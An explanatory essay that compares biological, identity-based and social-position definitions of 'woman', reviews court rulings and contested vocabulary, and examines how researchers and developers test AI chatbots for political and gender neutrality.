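On the biological account, a woman is an adult human female. The philosopher Alex Byrne defended this account in a 2020 paper. One of his arguments is that English has words for the adult females of other species, such as "vixen" for foxes and "doe" for deer, so it would be odd to have no everyday word for adult female humans, and "woman" is the obvious candidate. Many feminists who hold this view like that it implies nothing about how a woman should dress or behave. They also want a word for the people who can face discrimination over pregnancy. Critics reply that the traditional use of a word doesn't show how we should use it now. The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher adds that usage already varies, since many trans communities treat trans women as clear examples of women.

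On identity-based accounts, a woman is someone with a female gender identity, roughly a lasting sense of herself as a woman. People who hold this view think each person knows her own identity best and that others should not overrule her. Critics usually object that the definition is circular, because it uses "woman" to explain what a woman is. In 2016 Katharine Jenkins tried to avoid this by comparing gender identity to an internal map for the life of someone whom society classes as a woman. For example, a trans woman whom strangers take for a man may still feel that the rules about how women should look apply to her. But some women say they have no gender identity, only a sex.

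Sally Haslanger defined "woman" by social position in a 2000 paper. Roughly, she held that someone is a woman if other people systematically subordinate her, for example economically or legally, because they see or imagine bodily features that they take as signs of a female's role in reproduction. Haslanger was asking which concept would help feminists fight injustice, not reporting how people use the word. On her account, a queen whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, and if sexism ended there would be females but no women, which she would welcome. Jenkins objected that the account leaves out trans women whom everyone takes for men, and proposed that feminists use an identity-based concept alongside Haslanger's.

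| Is this person a woman? | Biological | Identity-based | Haslanger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans woman whom people take for female and subordinate for it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trans woman whom everyone takes for a man | No | Yes | No |
| Trans man whom everyone takes for a man | Yes | No | No |
| Queen whom nobody subordinates | Yes | Yes, if she identifies as one | No |

The accounts agree about most people but disagree about trans people, who are the subject of the contested questions. Byrne was mainly describing how English speakers use a word, and Haslanger was proposing a better use for it, so they could both be right.

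### One student in three vocabularies

In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the US Supreme Court's ruling on school sport, the justices described the same student in different terms. Brett Kavanaugh, for the majority, called B.P.J. "a biological male who identifies as female" and recounted the student's childhood using the initials instead of pronouns. Sonia Sotomayor wrote of "a transgender girl" and used "she". Clarence Thomas cited Byrne's paper, said that men and boys with gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between sex and gender identity) are not women or girls, and argued that people who use language to obscure this are lying to the public.

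Journalists made similar choices. Lucas and O'Neil (2026) headlined their report *Supreme Court Rules on State Laws Excluding Men From Women's Sports*, while Reichmann and Butler used *Supreme Court sides with GOP states on anti-trans sports ban*. CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds state bans on transgender athletes* uses both "biological sex" and "assigned male at birth".

Clinicians first spoke of assigning a sex to infants with ambiguous genitals, because somebody had to decide. When used for everyone, "sex assigned at birth" suggests a decision that could have gone the other way. Critics object that a midwife observes a baby's sex, and that a scan has often shown it months earlier. But "biological sex" can suggest that biology gives a single answer and that a trans person's sense of her gender is unreal. Trans people who have taken hormones for years also point out that their bodies have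 changed biologically. Sotomayor's phrase, "sex identified at birth", is somewhere between the two, since "identified" implies that there was something to find.

"Biological sex" and "sex assigned at birth" pick out the same people in nearly every case. In *Sex And Gender After For Women Scotland* (2026), the law firm Russell-Cooke even explains "biological sex" as the sex someone was assigned at birth. The choice of phrase also doesn't have to decide how people answer a question. In a February 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Americans favoured laws requiring trans athletes to compete on teams that match the sex they were assigned at birth, although many campaigners for such laws dislike that phrase.

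Pronouns are harder to avoid. People who think "she" indicates a person's sex will regard it as false, or at best polite, when applied to a trans woman, while people who think it indicates gender will regard "he" as false and insulting. In 2018 the philosophers Robin Dembroff and Daniel Wodak argued that we should stop using gender-specific pronouns for anyone. This would treat everybody alike, but hardly any English speakers do it. Readers will notice if a writer calls most women "she" and only trans women "they", and the same applies to Kavanaugh's initials. Finnish speakers don't have this problem, because they use *hän* for both "he" and "she", but they still have to decide whom to call a woman.

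### When the male case passes as neutral

Feminists argued long before this dispute that a word or rule can seem neutral because people have stopped noticing whom it was made for. In *The Second Sex* (1949), Simone de Beauvoir observed that "man" could mean either a male or a human being in general. Men therefore counted both as one of the two sexes and as the standard human being, and women counted as the exception.

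The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon applied this idea to law in the 1980s. She argued that courts make men the measure of equality when they promise to treat women like men wherever women resemble men. For example, General Electric's disability plan covered illnesses and injuries that workers suffered outside work, but excluded pregnancy. In 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled that this was not sex discrimination, partly because the plan covered women for every risk it covered for men. That reasoning seems neutral only to someone who assumes the normal worker cannot become pregnant. Congress changed the law two years later.

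Both sides of the present dispute can use MacKinnon's argument. Some feminists say that writing "pregnant people" hides women again, this time behind a general term. Trans writers reply that most people treat a body that matches the person's gender as the normal human body. They use "cisgender" to name that case, so that it no longer passes as the standard one. Some women reject the word because they think it attributes a gender identity to them.

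Language models can also treat men as the default. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models speeches from the European Parliament and found that the models frequently classified female members as male and simulated women's votes less accurately than men's. Men outnumber women in the Parliament, so a model with no other clue would be right more often if it guessed "male", but all its mistakes would be about women.

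### Gilligan and Kohlberg

The psychologist Carol Gilligan found a male norm in a scale of moral development. Lawrence Kohlberg had asked people about moral dilemmas and sorted their reasons into six stages, from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal principles of justice at stage 6. At stage 3 a person thinks mainly about helping and pleasing those around her, and at stage 4 about law and social order. Kohlberg based the stages on a study of 84 boys. Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) argues that a concern for relationships counted as immaturity on his scale.

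In one of Kohlberg's dilemmas, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his wife's life, and the question is whether he should steal it. Jake, aged 11, said yes, because a life is worth more than money. Amy, also 11, said that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug but that his wife shouldn't die either. She reasoned that if he went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her, so they should talk it over and find another way to get the money. On Kohlberg's scale, Amy seemed a full stage behind Jake. Gilligan thought Amy had considered how Heinz should act, whereas Jake had considered only whether he should steal.

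Later reviews found little difference between the sexes. Lawrence Walker examined 79 studies in 1984, and in most of them males and females scored about the same. Where men scored higher, they often had more education or higher-status jobs than the women in the same study. In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined 113 studies of the kinds of reasons people give. Women appealed slightly more often to care (by 0.28 standard deviations) and men to justice (by 0.19). If scores follow a bell curve, the average woman relies on care more than about 61 per cent of men do.

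These results are strong evidence against the claim that Kohlberg's scale unfairly scores women lower, but they don't address Gilligan's complaint that it ranks justice above care. A scale can give men and women the same average score and still favor one view of what morality requires. Gilligan herself said the "different voice" was distinguished by its theme rather than the speaker's sex.

### Stipulated definitions

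An adviser could try to avoid the dispute over "woman" by saying what she means by the word. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether people disagree only about a word by banning it and seeing what dispute remains. Without "woman", Byrne and a defender of the identity-based account could agree about which athletes have gone through male puberty and which regard themselves as women. They might still disagree about who should run in which race. They would also disagree about who is entitled to the word, which matters because legal rights and social recognition come with it.

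Governments have stipulated definitions too. President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (2025), defines a female as a person "belonging, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell". Federal agencies must apply the order's definitions in all official business, including passports and prisons. In November 2025 the Supreme Court let the passport policy take effect while a legal challenge continued. The order calls the two sexes an "incontrovertible reality" and the idea that males can become women a "false claim", so it takes a side between the accounts rather than offering its definitions as a mere convention.

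In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. The judges treated this as a question of how to interpret one statute. Under the Act, a trans woman is therefore not a woman, even if she has a gender recognition certificate, the document with which trans people change their legal gender. The judges noted that the Act's rules on pregnancy would not work otherwise. They also said that if sex depended on a certificate, organisations would have to distinguish between trans people who have one and those who don't, without being able to ask. They added that trans people are still protected against discrimination on the ground of gender reassignment, and that a trans woman can claim sex discrimination if someone mistreats her because they perceive her as a woman.

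The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has changed its advice to British service providers more than once. According to the House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act*, the EHRC advised providers in 2011 to treat trans people according to the gender in which they present. In 2022 it said that a gender recognition certificate changes a person's legal sex under the Act, but that providers could still exclude trans people where this was proportionate. Since 5 August 2026, its statutory code has advised that only people of the same biological sex should use a single-sex toilet, changing room or rape crisis centre. Scottish Legal News' *EHRC code on single-sex spaces comes into force across Britain* notes that the code does not cover Northern Ireland. Mondaq's *The New EHRC Code Of Practice For Service Providers* (2026) explains that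 it does not apply to employers either, and that providers must still show that a single-sex service is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

The definitions have not ended the dispute. Holyrood's *EHRC chair* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the commission's chair said fear was "being stoked" about the code, while LGBT groups told members of the Scottish Parliament that trans people were in "misery". Russell-Cooke reported that charities were still asking what they needed to do.

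Even two biological definitions can give different results. A person with complete androgen insensitivity syndrome has XY chromosomes and internal testes, but her body does not respond to testosterone, and doctors usually register her as a girl. The British court defined biological sex as sex at birth, which seems to make her female if that means the sex registered at birth. Trump's definition is based on reproductive cells and may make her male, because testes normally produce the smaller cell, sperm, although hers produce none. An adviser who chooses a definition should therefore say which one and why it suits the question.

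### Each side's own terms

An adviser could describe each side's position in the words its supporters use, instead of choosing one vocabulary. This works well for reporting arguments. People already do it with "pro-life" and "pro-choice", which they can use as names without endorsing either description. It works less well for the words each side uses about its opponents. In *Pro-trans groups challenge EHRC guidance on single-sex spaces*, Sugg (2026) quotes a campaigner who called the code "transphobic", which the EHRC is unlikely to accept as a neutral description. An adviser can use a group's name for itself without adopting its name for its opponents, but some people object even to using a group's name for itself. Thomas wrote that people who "claim transgender status" could more accurately be described as experiencing gender dysphoria.

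Readers may also learn less about the facts if each side gives its own account of events. In February 2026 the High Court in London dismissed a challenge to the EHRC's interim guidance. Wells reported the judgment in *High Court rules trans women can use women's toilets*. The campaign group Labour Women's Declaration instead stressed, in LabourList's *This ruling should now remove any remaining barrier to approval* (2026), that "trans-identified people" have no legal right to use single-sex spaces on the basis of gender identity.

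Both accounts have some basis in the judgment. Solicitors Journal's *Good Law Project v EHRC* explains that, according to the judge, a facility stops being single-sex if trans people use it contrary to their biological sex, but the law doesn't necessarily stop providers from offering trans-inclusive facilities as well. An adviser explaining this might say that a gym can sometimes open an extra changing room to "women and trans women". But that phrase implies trans women are not women. "Females and trans women" would be clearer, though some trans women would object to that too. The adviser can quote each side's terms, but she still needs her own words for what the judge decided.

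### Splitting the question by purpose

When people need to know who is a woman, they usually have a particular decision to make, and different facts matter to different decisions. They seldom need one answer for every purpose.

| Purpose | Facts that may matter | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | Puberty, strength, the kind of event | How to weigh fairness, safety and inclusion |
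| Prisons | Offending history, physical risk, vulnerability | How much risk is acceptable, and for whom |
| Medicine | Organs, hormones, past treatment | How to word records and invitations to screening |
| Courtesy | How a person wishes people to address her | Whether it is dishonest to use a word one thinks inaccurate |

In medicine, this removes most of the difficulty. A trans man who has a cervix may need screening for cervical cancer, and a doctor can tell him so regardless of what she thinks the word "man" means.

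Neutral wording is harder to find in sport. Asking whether people who have gone through male puberty should compete in women's events avoids both "men" and "trans women", but it assumes that puberty matters rather than sex as such, which is part of what the justices disagreed about. B.P.J. took puberty blockers, and the majority held that states could exclude such students even if they have no physical advantage. An adviser would do better to ask first whether eligibility should depend on sex or on physical advantage and then, if it depends on advantage, which athletes have one. People on both sides could recognise their dispute in those questions. According to NHPR's *Supreme Court upholds bans on transgender athletes* (2026), the ruling left some decisions open, including those about recreational leagues and young children's sports.

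The philosopher Jennifer Saul considered a stronger version of this approach, on which the meaning of "woman" varies with the standards people apply in a given setting. She worried that this does too little for trans women, because a trans woman who says she is a woman would speak truly in some settings, but someone who denies it would speak truly in others. The UK Supreme Court had a practical objection to varying the meaning within a single Act, because organisations need to know whom their duties concern. But British law does vary the meaning between Acts, since a trans woman with a certificate is still legally a woman for some purposes outside the Equality Act.

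An adviser can avoid Saul's problem by treating each decision separately without claiming that the word "woman" changes its meaning. She can say that a prison and a running club need to consider different things, and leave open who is a woman. This won't satisfy people who think one answer should apply everywhere, whether they agree with Trump or believe that everyone should treat trans women as women in every setting. But it lets people who disagree about the word discuss what to do, and of the three approaches it is the most useful to someone with a decision to make.

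### How AI systems handle these questions

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini said it was wrong to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a trans woman, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The White House cited a similar answer in its July 2025 order on AI procurement. In a 2024 paper, Raluca Fulgu and Valerio Capraro reported that GPT-4 accepted abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but not abusing a woman. GPT-4 showed no such difference for torture, although torture is worse. They suggested that the bias was specific to kinds of violence that are prominent in debates about gender equality. If so, the model was reacting more to a sensitive word than to the harm.

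Models also differ from one another. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models' answers with men's and women's values. GPT's answers were significantly closer to women's values. Those of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek were mostly neutral, meaning about as close to men's values as to women's, with a slight tendency toward women's. Many men and women could still reject a neutral answer in this sense. Grok stood out on gender in the Chalmers University of Technology study of Swedish politics, and Stray and colleagues found that Grok's default answers leaned conservative on trans athletes.

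Pronoun studies usually test whether a model uses the pronouns a person has chosen. In 2023 Tamanna Hossain and colleagues told models which pronouns a person used and asked them to fill in a blank. The models were correct 34 per cent of the time for "they" and 8 per cent for newer pronouns such as "xe". *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) extends the test to more recent models and adds the task of inferring a person's gender identity from the pronouns in a text.

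These tests count the pronoun a person has chosen as the right answer, which someone who thinks pronouns indicate sex would dispute in some cases. A developer can still defend this standard as courtesy. If a user asks for help with an email about a colleague called Sam and says that Sam uses "they", the user presumably wants the email to say "they". That defence doesn't cover a user who asks whether Sam is right to want "they", because that is a normative question and the model's choice of pronoun may suggest an answer before the model gives any reasons.

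## Whether an AI answer can be tested for neutrality

Researchers who count a person's chosen pronoun as the right answer have already decided what pronouns indicate. Anyone who tests AI answers for political slant has to make similar decisions, such as which arguments to call left-wing and which opinions to treat as the two sides. People who reject those decisions will reject the result too, even if the researchers counted correctly. A useful test therefore needs a standard that doesn't already favour one side.

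Careful researchers could disagree about whether an AI answer is neutral because they might test it in different ways. Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal, and a system replies that it should be in the early months, though many people regard it as killing. One researcher might call the reply balanced because it mentions both sides. Another might find it closer to one party's policy than to another's. A third might check whether the system argues for a ban as well as it argues for legal abortion, and a fourth might ask people on both sides what they think of the reply.

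### Counting which sides appear

The Washington Post took the first approach in June 2026, in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The newspaper asked several models American political questions and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

The OpenAI model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers. Its answers supported electing the president by popular vote, raising taxes on the wealthy and having a single public insurer pay for everyone's health care. Google's Gemini gave arguments from both sides in 93 per cent of its answers. According to Business Today, Anthropic's Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in the rest. Elon Musk's Grok gave only left-leaning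 arguments in 40 per cent, only right-leaning ones in 33 per cent and both in 27 per cent.

An average would hide much of this. If we subtract the right-only answers from the left-only ones, Grok and Gemini both lean left by 7 percentage points. But Gemini gave 7 per cent left-only answers and no right-only ones, so it nearly always presents both sides, while Grok usually presents only one. On trans rights, for example, Grok took only a right-leaning position, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

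The Post's method depends on what the reporter considered left-leaning. Arguments against the death penalty are left-leaning by American party standards, yet the Catholic Church opposes both executions and abortion. The method also treats every question as having two sides worth presenting. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that conquest could strengthen the American economy. Gemini's answer therefore counted as more balanced than the others, though many people would call it false balance.

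The reporter at least applied the categories consistently. The Post asked each question five times. It also had one of OpenAI's smaller models sort the answers, and the model's sorting matched the reporter's in 98 per cent of cases. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude generally has more room for context.

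### Comparing answers with party positions

In a country with several parties, researchers can avoid the labels "left" and "right" by asking which party an answer most resembles. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues did this before Sweden's election of 13 September 2026 in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). Between 30 July and 12 August, they gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions, on 107 proposals. Each task had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, for a total of 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 overall. Only Grok stood out clearly from the other chatbots.

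Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories, from wholly for the proposal (+2) through balanced or unclear (0) to wholly against it (−2). The researchers averaged these scores for each model and proposal, using only the neutral requests. They took the parties' positions from online questionnaires that help Swedes choose a party, scoring "completely agree" as +2, "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "completely disagree" as −2.

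One proposal was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Grok refused three times and wrote 74 other texts: 11 wholly in favour (+2), 1 mostly in favour (+1), 25 balanced or unclear (0), 17 mostly against (−1) and 20 wholly against (−2). The average score of the 74 texts is −0.46. The Liberals disagreed with the proposal (−1), the Social Democrats completely disagreed (−2) and the Greens completely agreed (+2). Grok was 0.54 points from the Liberals, 1.54 from the Social Democrats and 2.46 from the Greens.

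On average, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. But the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

The party scores make that conclusion less certain, because parties cannot score 0. A model that wrote balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, which is 1 point from a party that agrees and 2 from a party that completely agrees. On the third legal gender, it would be closest to the Liberals only because they opposed it more mildly. Over all the proposals, it would be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whether left or right. A model's nearest party may therefore depend more on how emphatic the parties are than on which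 way the model leans.

The wording of the tasks mattered too. Even in the neutral version, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, though few people want both. They seem to have argued for whatever the task mentioned. One example the researchers give of a neutral request is to write an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an essay in favour.

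Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all six received the same requests. Grok was more conservative than the others on both the third legal gender (−0.46) and the repeal (+1.92). It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. All these scores rely on Gemini 2.5 Flash's sorting, which the researchers had not finished checking against human judgement.

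Danish researchers who tested several leading chatbots in February and March 2026 were harsher, calling them biased and recommending against using them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

### Tests that developers run

Anthropic measures neutrality of treatment with a method called Paired Prompts, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). A model receives two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a Republican health policy and one for an essay in favour of a Democratic one. A grader checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

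Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view in 46 per cent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. A model can therefore argue equally well for both sides even though most of its responses leave out the opposing view.

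Anthropic ran Claude with the standing instructions it uses in its own app but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so the conditions were not quite equal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Human graders agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise. But agreement doesn't prove that the models are right. Harding's warning about shared biases applies here too, because two models that learned from much the same text may have many of the same biases.

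Paired Prompts is useful for testing how a model helps with essays, but much less useful for testing the answer it gives by default. A model could write excellent essays for and against legal abortion and still answer "yes" whenever a user asks whether abortion should be legal. The test also requires equally strong evidence for both sides, which a truthful model cannot always provide.

OpenAI uses a rubric, a list of faults for a grader to look for. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) names five:

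- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. One neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", and a charged liberal question on another topic is about why the country is funding "racist border militarization". GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier ones. Charged questions produced more bias, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

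Even the model answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score 0. The rubric also settles a philosophical dispute in advance, because a system that concludes on the merits that the death penalty is wrong commits the third fault, however good its reasons are. Someone must decide which viewpoints are "legitimate" before a grader can look for the fourth fault.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most users are not asking about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones.

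### Why GPT looks slanted in one test and neutral in another

These tests can rank the same company's models very differently.

| Test | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired Prompts, November 2025: even-handedness | GPT-5: 89% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Grok 4: 96% |
| Washington Post, June 2026: left only / both sides / right only | GPT-5.5: 80 / 17 / 3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7 / 93 / 0% | Claude Opus 4.8: 43 / 57 / 0% | Grok 4.3: 40 / 27 / 33% |
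| Swedish study, July–August 2026: proposals on which most texts were balanced or unclear, out of 107 | GPT Chat Latest: 77 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 43 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 31 | Grok 4.3: 9 |

OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test and the most balanced texts in the Swedish one. One possible reason is that the Post limited answers to 30 words, which is enough for a conclusion and a reason but leaves little room for the opposing case. The Swedish test allowed several hundred words, enough to set out both sides. But Gemini presented both sides in 30 words almost every time, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. It may matter most for a model that puts its conclusion first and its qualifications later.

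The tasks also differed. The Post asked questions, which invite an answer. The Swedish researchers asked for pieces of writing, and some of these, such as policy analyses, normally cover several views.

Whether an answer looks neutral also depends on the country. In the United States, single-payer health care is a left-wing demand and the death penalty has had majority support for decades. In Sweden, taxes already pay for most health care, and no party in parliament campaigns for the death penalty. The same opinions could therefore look partisan to an American reporter and unremarkable to a Swede. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study of American politics found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

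The two tests may have used different models. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) identifies the model in the Post's test as GPT-5.5. The Swedish researchers requested "GPT Chat Latest", a label that OpenAI can attach to different models over time, and received a version dated 5 May 2026.

Length probably matters, but there is some evidence that GPT leans left on American questions even in longer answers. When Stray and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for answers of about 150 words, people on the liberal side of an issue liked them considerably better than people on the conservative side did. To separate the explanations, researchers could put the same questions to one version of the model in both countries, with limits of 30 and 300 words. Until then, it is reasonable to believe both results, since GPT may lean left when it has to answer an American question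 in a sentence or two and still write balanced essays about Swedish policy.

### Asking readers

Researchers can let the public judge which answers lean left, rather than decide themselves. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,000 Americans AI answers to political questions that the Post later reused, and asked which party each answer favoured. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant in most companies' models, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Hall told the Post that participants preferred neutral answers, even to ones that matched their party.

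When people on the left say that an answer leans left, their judgement is hard to dismiss as partisan. But readers judge slant relative to their own views. An answer that seems moderate to a socialist may seem left-wing to a free-market conservative, so the average rating depends on who takes part. Readers may also see no slant in an unhelpful answer, such as a refusal to discuss abortion.

Partisans can see bias in even-handed reports too. In a 1985 study, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students at Stanford the same American television news broadcasts about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Each group thought the broadcasts were biased against its side and would turn neutral viewers against it. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, and many later studies have found it.

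The effect makes complaints an unreliable sign of slant, because an even-handed answer may attract them from both sides. Nor do complaints from both sides prove that an answer is balanced, though editors sometimes think so. A careless report may also offend both sides, and a slanted one may offend one side for good reasons and the other out of habit.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray's standard of maximum equal approval uses the opinions of both sides without requiring either to be impartial. Mediators stay neutral so that both parties will keep trusting them, and Stray and colleagues think at least some AI systems should stay neutral for the same reason. They worry that otherwise each political camp will have its own source. They also see a place for systems built to campaign.

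Applying the standard means considering every answer a system could give to a question and how much each side would approve of it. The first step is to rule out any answer if conservatives would prefer a different one and liberals would like that one at least as much, or the reverse. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less.

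The next step is to choose the answer on the frontier for which the two sides' approval scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, are closest, meaning that |*s*₁ − *s*₂| is smallest. One could instead choose the answer whose ratio of scores is closest to 1, or the one whose lower score is highest. If an answer on the frontier has exactly equal scores, all three methods select it. Stray and colleagues expect that such an answer will normally exist, because a writer can shift approval slightly from one side to the other by changing a few words.

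Nobody can collect ratings of every possible answer, so the researchers tested a small number. They chose 20 American issues that turn on values, such as gun control and the minimum wage, and took 200 questions from posts on Reddit, an online forum. Some were worded neutrally and others angrily. Five models gave their default answers. For each question, GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing summary of the trade-offs.

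The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans, who each stated a position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each issue without knowing which model had written it. The researchers sorted people by their position on the issue rather than by party, so someone who supports both legal abortion and the death penalty counted as liberal on abortion and conservative on the death penalty. They converted agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" to a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with 0.5 for neither agreement nor disagreement and 0.75 for agreement. A score of 0.68 therefore does not mean that 68 per cent of people approved.

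| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Non-reasoning, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
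| GPT-5.4, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

Grok's default answers show why equal approval isn't enough to establish neutrality. Liberals and conservatives rated them almost identically, but each side rated the balanced answers 0.08 points higher. Grok's answers reached the frontier on only one issue. The similar averages also hid differences between issues. Liberals approved of its answers on abortion and affirmative action more than conservatives did, while conservatives approved more of its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

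GPT's default answers, by contrast, were on the frontier for 15 of the 20 issues, because replacing them would usually have lowered approval on the liberal side. But the liberal side rated them 0.12 points higher than the conservative side did, the largest gap among the defaults.

The balanced answers were on the frontier for 17 issues. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 detailed instructions for writing these answers and did not ask the other companies' models to do the same, so the result is better evidence for the format than for GPT's superiority over those models. The balanced answers could have missed the frontier if GPT had chosen weaker arguments for one side, or if one side had distrusted AI more.

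### When people object to hearing the other side

On average, participants' approval was less than 10 per cent lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued for their own side. The largest drop was on abortion, where approval was 26 per cent lower among people who think it should be illegal in all or most cases. On moving money from the police to social services, approval among liberals was 14 per cent lower.

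Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote that there "are not two sides of this coin" when asked about school vouchers. But the balanced answers also ended by describing a trade-off. Sandel's argument about setting abortion aside suggests why an opponent of abortion might reject that ending even if the two paragraphs before it were equally good. Someone who thinks abortion kills a child will not accept that the child's life is one consideration to trade against others. Her low rating may express a reasonable objection to that claim rather than intolerance of her opponents.

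Even so, most participants were much less hostile than the students in the 1985 experiment. Stray and colleagues also asked for reactions to statements such as "This AI response is fair" and averaged each person's ratings. For balanced answers, 4 per cent of these ratings were very low and 42 per cent were very high. On average, participants' agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2 per cent lower when it was balanced than when it took their side. Many people seem able to like an answer less without thinking it less fair.

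The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Vallone and his colleagues recruited students who cared strongly about a recent massacre, whereas many people have an opinion about the minimum wage without feeling threatened by the opposing view. The balanced answers also gave each side its own paragraph, so readers could easily find their own case. Television reporters mix facts and judgements, so viewers have more room to suspect a hidden purpose. Questions in practice may be more emotionally charged than most of the issues in the study, and people approved less of answers to charged questions than to neutral ones.

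Distrust of AI can distort the standard if one side has more of it. Suppose a system's answers can range from wholly liberal (0) to wholly conservative (1). Along this scale, conservative approval rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.80, while liberal approval falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.50. Both are 0.65 at the midpoint, 0.5. If conservatives come to distrust AI and rate every answer 0.06 lower, approval is instead equal at 0.6. The "neutral" answer has become more conservative, although nobody has changed their mind about the issue. If liberals became equally distrustful, it would return to the midpoint.

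### Neutral, or only acceptable

Stray and colleagues would say that this is no objection, because neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree. On that view, an answer is neutral by definition if it wins as much approval as possible from both sides. But people usually want more from neutrality than their own satisfaction. If both parents in a custody dispute love a mediator because she flatters them, they trust her, but she may not have treated them fairly.

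Approval could differ from fair treatment for several reasons. One is that somebody has to choose the sides. For each issue, Stray and colleagues selected a question from past surveys that seemed to capture the main disagreement. On sport, they asked about policies requiring trans athletes to compete on teams that match "the sex they were assigned at birth", a disputed phrase. They put people who would allow abortion in every case on the same side as people who would allow it only in most cases.

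They suggest that researchers could instead identify the sides from how opinions are distributed. If an answer has room for four positions, any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population should have a position that represents it. This replaces the researcher's judgement about which views are plausible with a count of how many people hold them. But someone still has to choose the number of positions and decide whose opinions to count. Fetuses and chickens cannot rate an answer, and a survey of American voters in 1858 would have left out everyone who was enslaved.

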